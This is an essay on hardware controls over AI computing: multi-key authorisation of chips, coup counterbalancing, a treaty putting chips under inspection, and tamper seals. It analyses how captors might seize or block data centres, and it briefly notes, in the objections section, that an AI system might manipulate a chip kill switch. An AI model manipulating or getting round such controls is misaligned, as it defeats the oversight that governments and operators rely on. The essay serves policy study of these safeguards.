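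The comparison works better for preventing unauthorized use than for preventing denial of use, since the lock could not stop a mutinous crew from refusing to fire or wrecking the weapon. It protected the president's control from the crew, but could not stop a president from misusing the codes.

A nuclear weapon is normally idle, so keeping it locked causes little disruption. A data centre earns money only while it runs, so its operator would want approvals to be as quick and automatic as possible. Even the nuclear forces may have felt this pressure. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that for years the unlocking code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, so the lock would have delayed nobody. The Air Force has denied it. If a missile force could be tempted to do this, a company losing $20 million for each day of delay probably could be too.

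### Five keyholders

Multi-party authorisation requires a set number of separate keyholders to approve an action. Sastry and colleagues suggest that the keyholders for a large training run might include government regulators, independent auditors and an international body. The chips would start only when they received enough valid signatures.

Suppose there are five keyholders, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of capturing each one's key by bribery, threats or theft. He can use the machines if he captures the required number of keys. He can block everyone else if the remaining keyholders have fewer than that number.

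| Keys needed | Chance that the captor can use the machines | Chance that he can block their use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If five keyholders each have an independent 90 per cent chance of holding out against a captor, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. When any one key is enough, the captor succeeds in the other 41 per cent of cases. Requiring all five keys almost eliminates unauthorised use, but the captor can then stop everything by capturing a single key, which also has a 41 per cent chance of happening.

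The best number of keys to require depends on how much worse it is for a captor to use the machines than to block them. Requiring three keys gives the lowest expected loss if use is between one and nine times as bad as blocking, and requiring four is best between nine and 729 times. Requiring all five is best only above 729 times, so a unanimous rule makes sense for very few actions.

Independence among keyholders matters even more than the number of keys. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a single event, such as a coup in the country where all five keyholders live, captures all of them, while each keyholder's overall risk stays at 10 per cent. The chance of capturing at least three of the five keys rises from 0.9 to 5.1 per cent, and the chance of capturing all five rises from 0.001 to 5 per cent. Requiring five keys instead of three then adds almost no protection. Keyholders in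 different countries, with different employers and different software, would add more protection than extra keyholders in the same ministry.

A site could also have different rules for different actions. Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset" that would let chips keep running small jobs and approved models even if nobody renewed their licences. Only larger or riskier work would need the keyholders' approval, so a deadlock among them would not shut down a hospital's computers. But someone who seized the site could use the same baseline, which might be enough if he only wanted to run a finished model.

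### Counterbalancing

Rulers divided control of their soldiers among separate forces, a practice called counterbalancing, long before anyone thought of dividing control of chips. Coups succeed less often against rulers who do this. In De Bruin's research, however, counterbalancing does not seem to reduce the number of attempts, and creating a new force makes an attempt more likely in the following year, probably because army officers see the new force as a threat to their position.

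Sudan shows how much harm this can do. President Omar al-Bashir built up the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces partly as protection against his own army. In April 2019 their commander joined the generals who overthrew him. Four years later the paramilitaries and the army were at war in Khartoum, and in 2024 the paramilitaries switched off the city's data centres.

Counterbalancing can also weaken a country against foreign enemies. Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist who compared armies in the Vietnam and Iran–Iraq wars, found that regimes preoccupied with coups tended to restrict training, promote officers for loyalty and keep commanders from sharing information. These measures made it harder to plot a coup but also to fight a war.

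At a data centre, the equivalent would be to divide control of the gates, the power and the administrators' credentials among groups that answer to different people. This would make it harder for anyone who seized the site to use its computers, but it would also give more people the ability to block their use.

Dividing digital keys has a clear advantage over dividing armed forces, because a disloyal keyholder can approve or block a computing job but can't use the key to overthrow the government by force.

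### Gathering the chips under inspection

Inspectors would have to do much of the enforcement until chips can enforce rules reliably. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council that could later admit other states.

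The treaty would ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities, and intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and hardware mechanisms might later do some of the inspectors' work. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms.

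The limit of 16 chips would prevent large secret training runs much better than small ones. Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second at its peak and 30 per cent of that in practice. At the lower rate, 16 H100s would take about 6.7 years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but 24 days to reach 10²².

If its 150,000 accelerators were no faster than H100s, the imagined site could reach 10²⁴ operations in about six hours. A government that expelled the inspectors could therefore break the main limit before other governments had agreed on a statement. Inspectors can raise the alarm, but enforcing the treaty would then depend on sanctions or, as a last resort, on other states disrupting the project. The inspectors might still help restrain a domestic captor, because they would answer to governments he did not control.

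Such a treaty would restrict training more than use. People could keep running existing AI models, so someone who captured a monitored site might find both the machines and a capable model there. Gathering chips into fewer places would also make each place more valuable to capture. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan creates some routes to authoritarian power, but they think the present course creates more. They also accept that the plan would give up the American lead and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

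Petrie and colleagues built a simple model of when states would keep to an agreement of this kind. They suggest it could hold if a state that broke away had at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, uncoordinated development carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and winning was less than 1.5 times as good as staying in the agreement.

These limits leave little margin. Suppose staying in is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. At the limits, breaking away is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01. A state that valued winning at 3 could easily justify leaving.

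### Objections and replies

Attackers would have reason to seize a switch that can stop thousands of data centres. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers, or even an AI system, might manipulate it. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025), Nvidia argued in 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because these would give hackers a way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* objects even to location checks on similar grounds.

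Dividing the switch among several keyholders guards well against abuse by one official or government. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses both giving every approver a veto and deciding by supermajority. But dividing the switch doesn't help if a flaw in the chip's software lets an attacker skip the approval check. This is one reason Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open to public inspection. They also offer a version that verifies claims without enforcing anything, which leaves no switch to seize but wouldn't stop someone who captured the chips from using them.

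Determined owners may also tamper with their chips, since they keep them for years and can practise on spares. Petrie and colleagues say that protection strong enough to resist a state could take several years to develop, and that early versions might rely on locks, seals and cameras.

Even imperfect seals could protect a large site fairly well, though. If a technician needs four hours to defeat the seal on each chip, unlocking 150,000 chips takes 600,000 hours, or a year's work for 300 people. Unlocking 1 per cent of them would take three people a year. The seals would therefore hinder a captor who wanted to train a large model much more than one who wanted to run a small service. A software flaw could undo this protection, because an attacker might be able to exploit it on every chip at once.

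Older chips lack these mechanisms. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers added hardware and changes to firmware or software as well as new chips, but an owner can usually undo a software change more easily. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip had the mechanisms, unprotected chips would make up only an eighth of the total after three years. That might be too little to compete in training the largest models, but it would be plenty for someone who seized those chips and wanted to run one.

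Foreign buyers may turn to other suppliers. Chinese officials have warned Nvidia about tracking features and possible backdoors, according to Vietnam Star. Nvidia has little business left to lose in China's data centres, where its sales were near zero by August 2026, so the greater risk is in places such as the Gulf and Southeast Asia. Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that buyers who accept tracking could get larger and faster shipments. That seems a fair trade for a location check. A licence that Washington could refuse to renew is much harder to sell, especially to governments that saw Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit and the Commerce Department end worldwide access to Anthropic's models in one evening.

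A buyer's government could ask for a key of its own. If any one of five keyholders could renew the licences, Washington could not shut down the buyer's machines by itself. But a captor would then need only one key to keep them running, and with the same odds as before, he would get at least one 41 per cent of the time.
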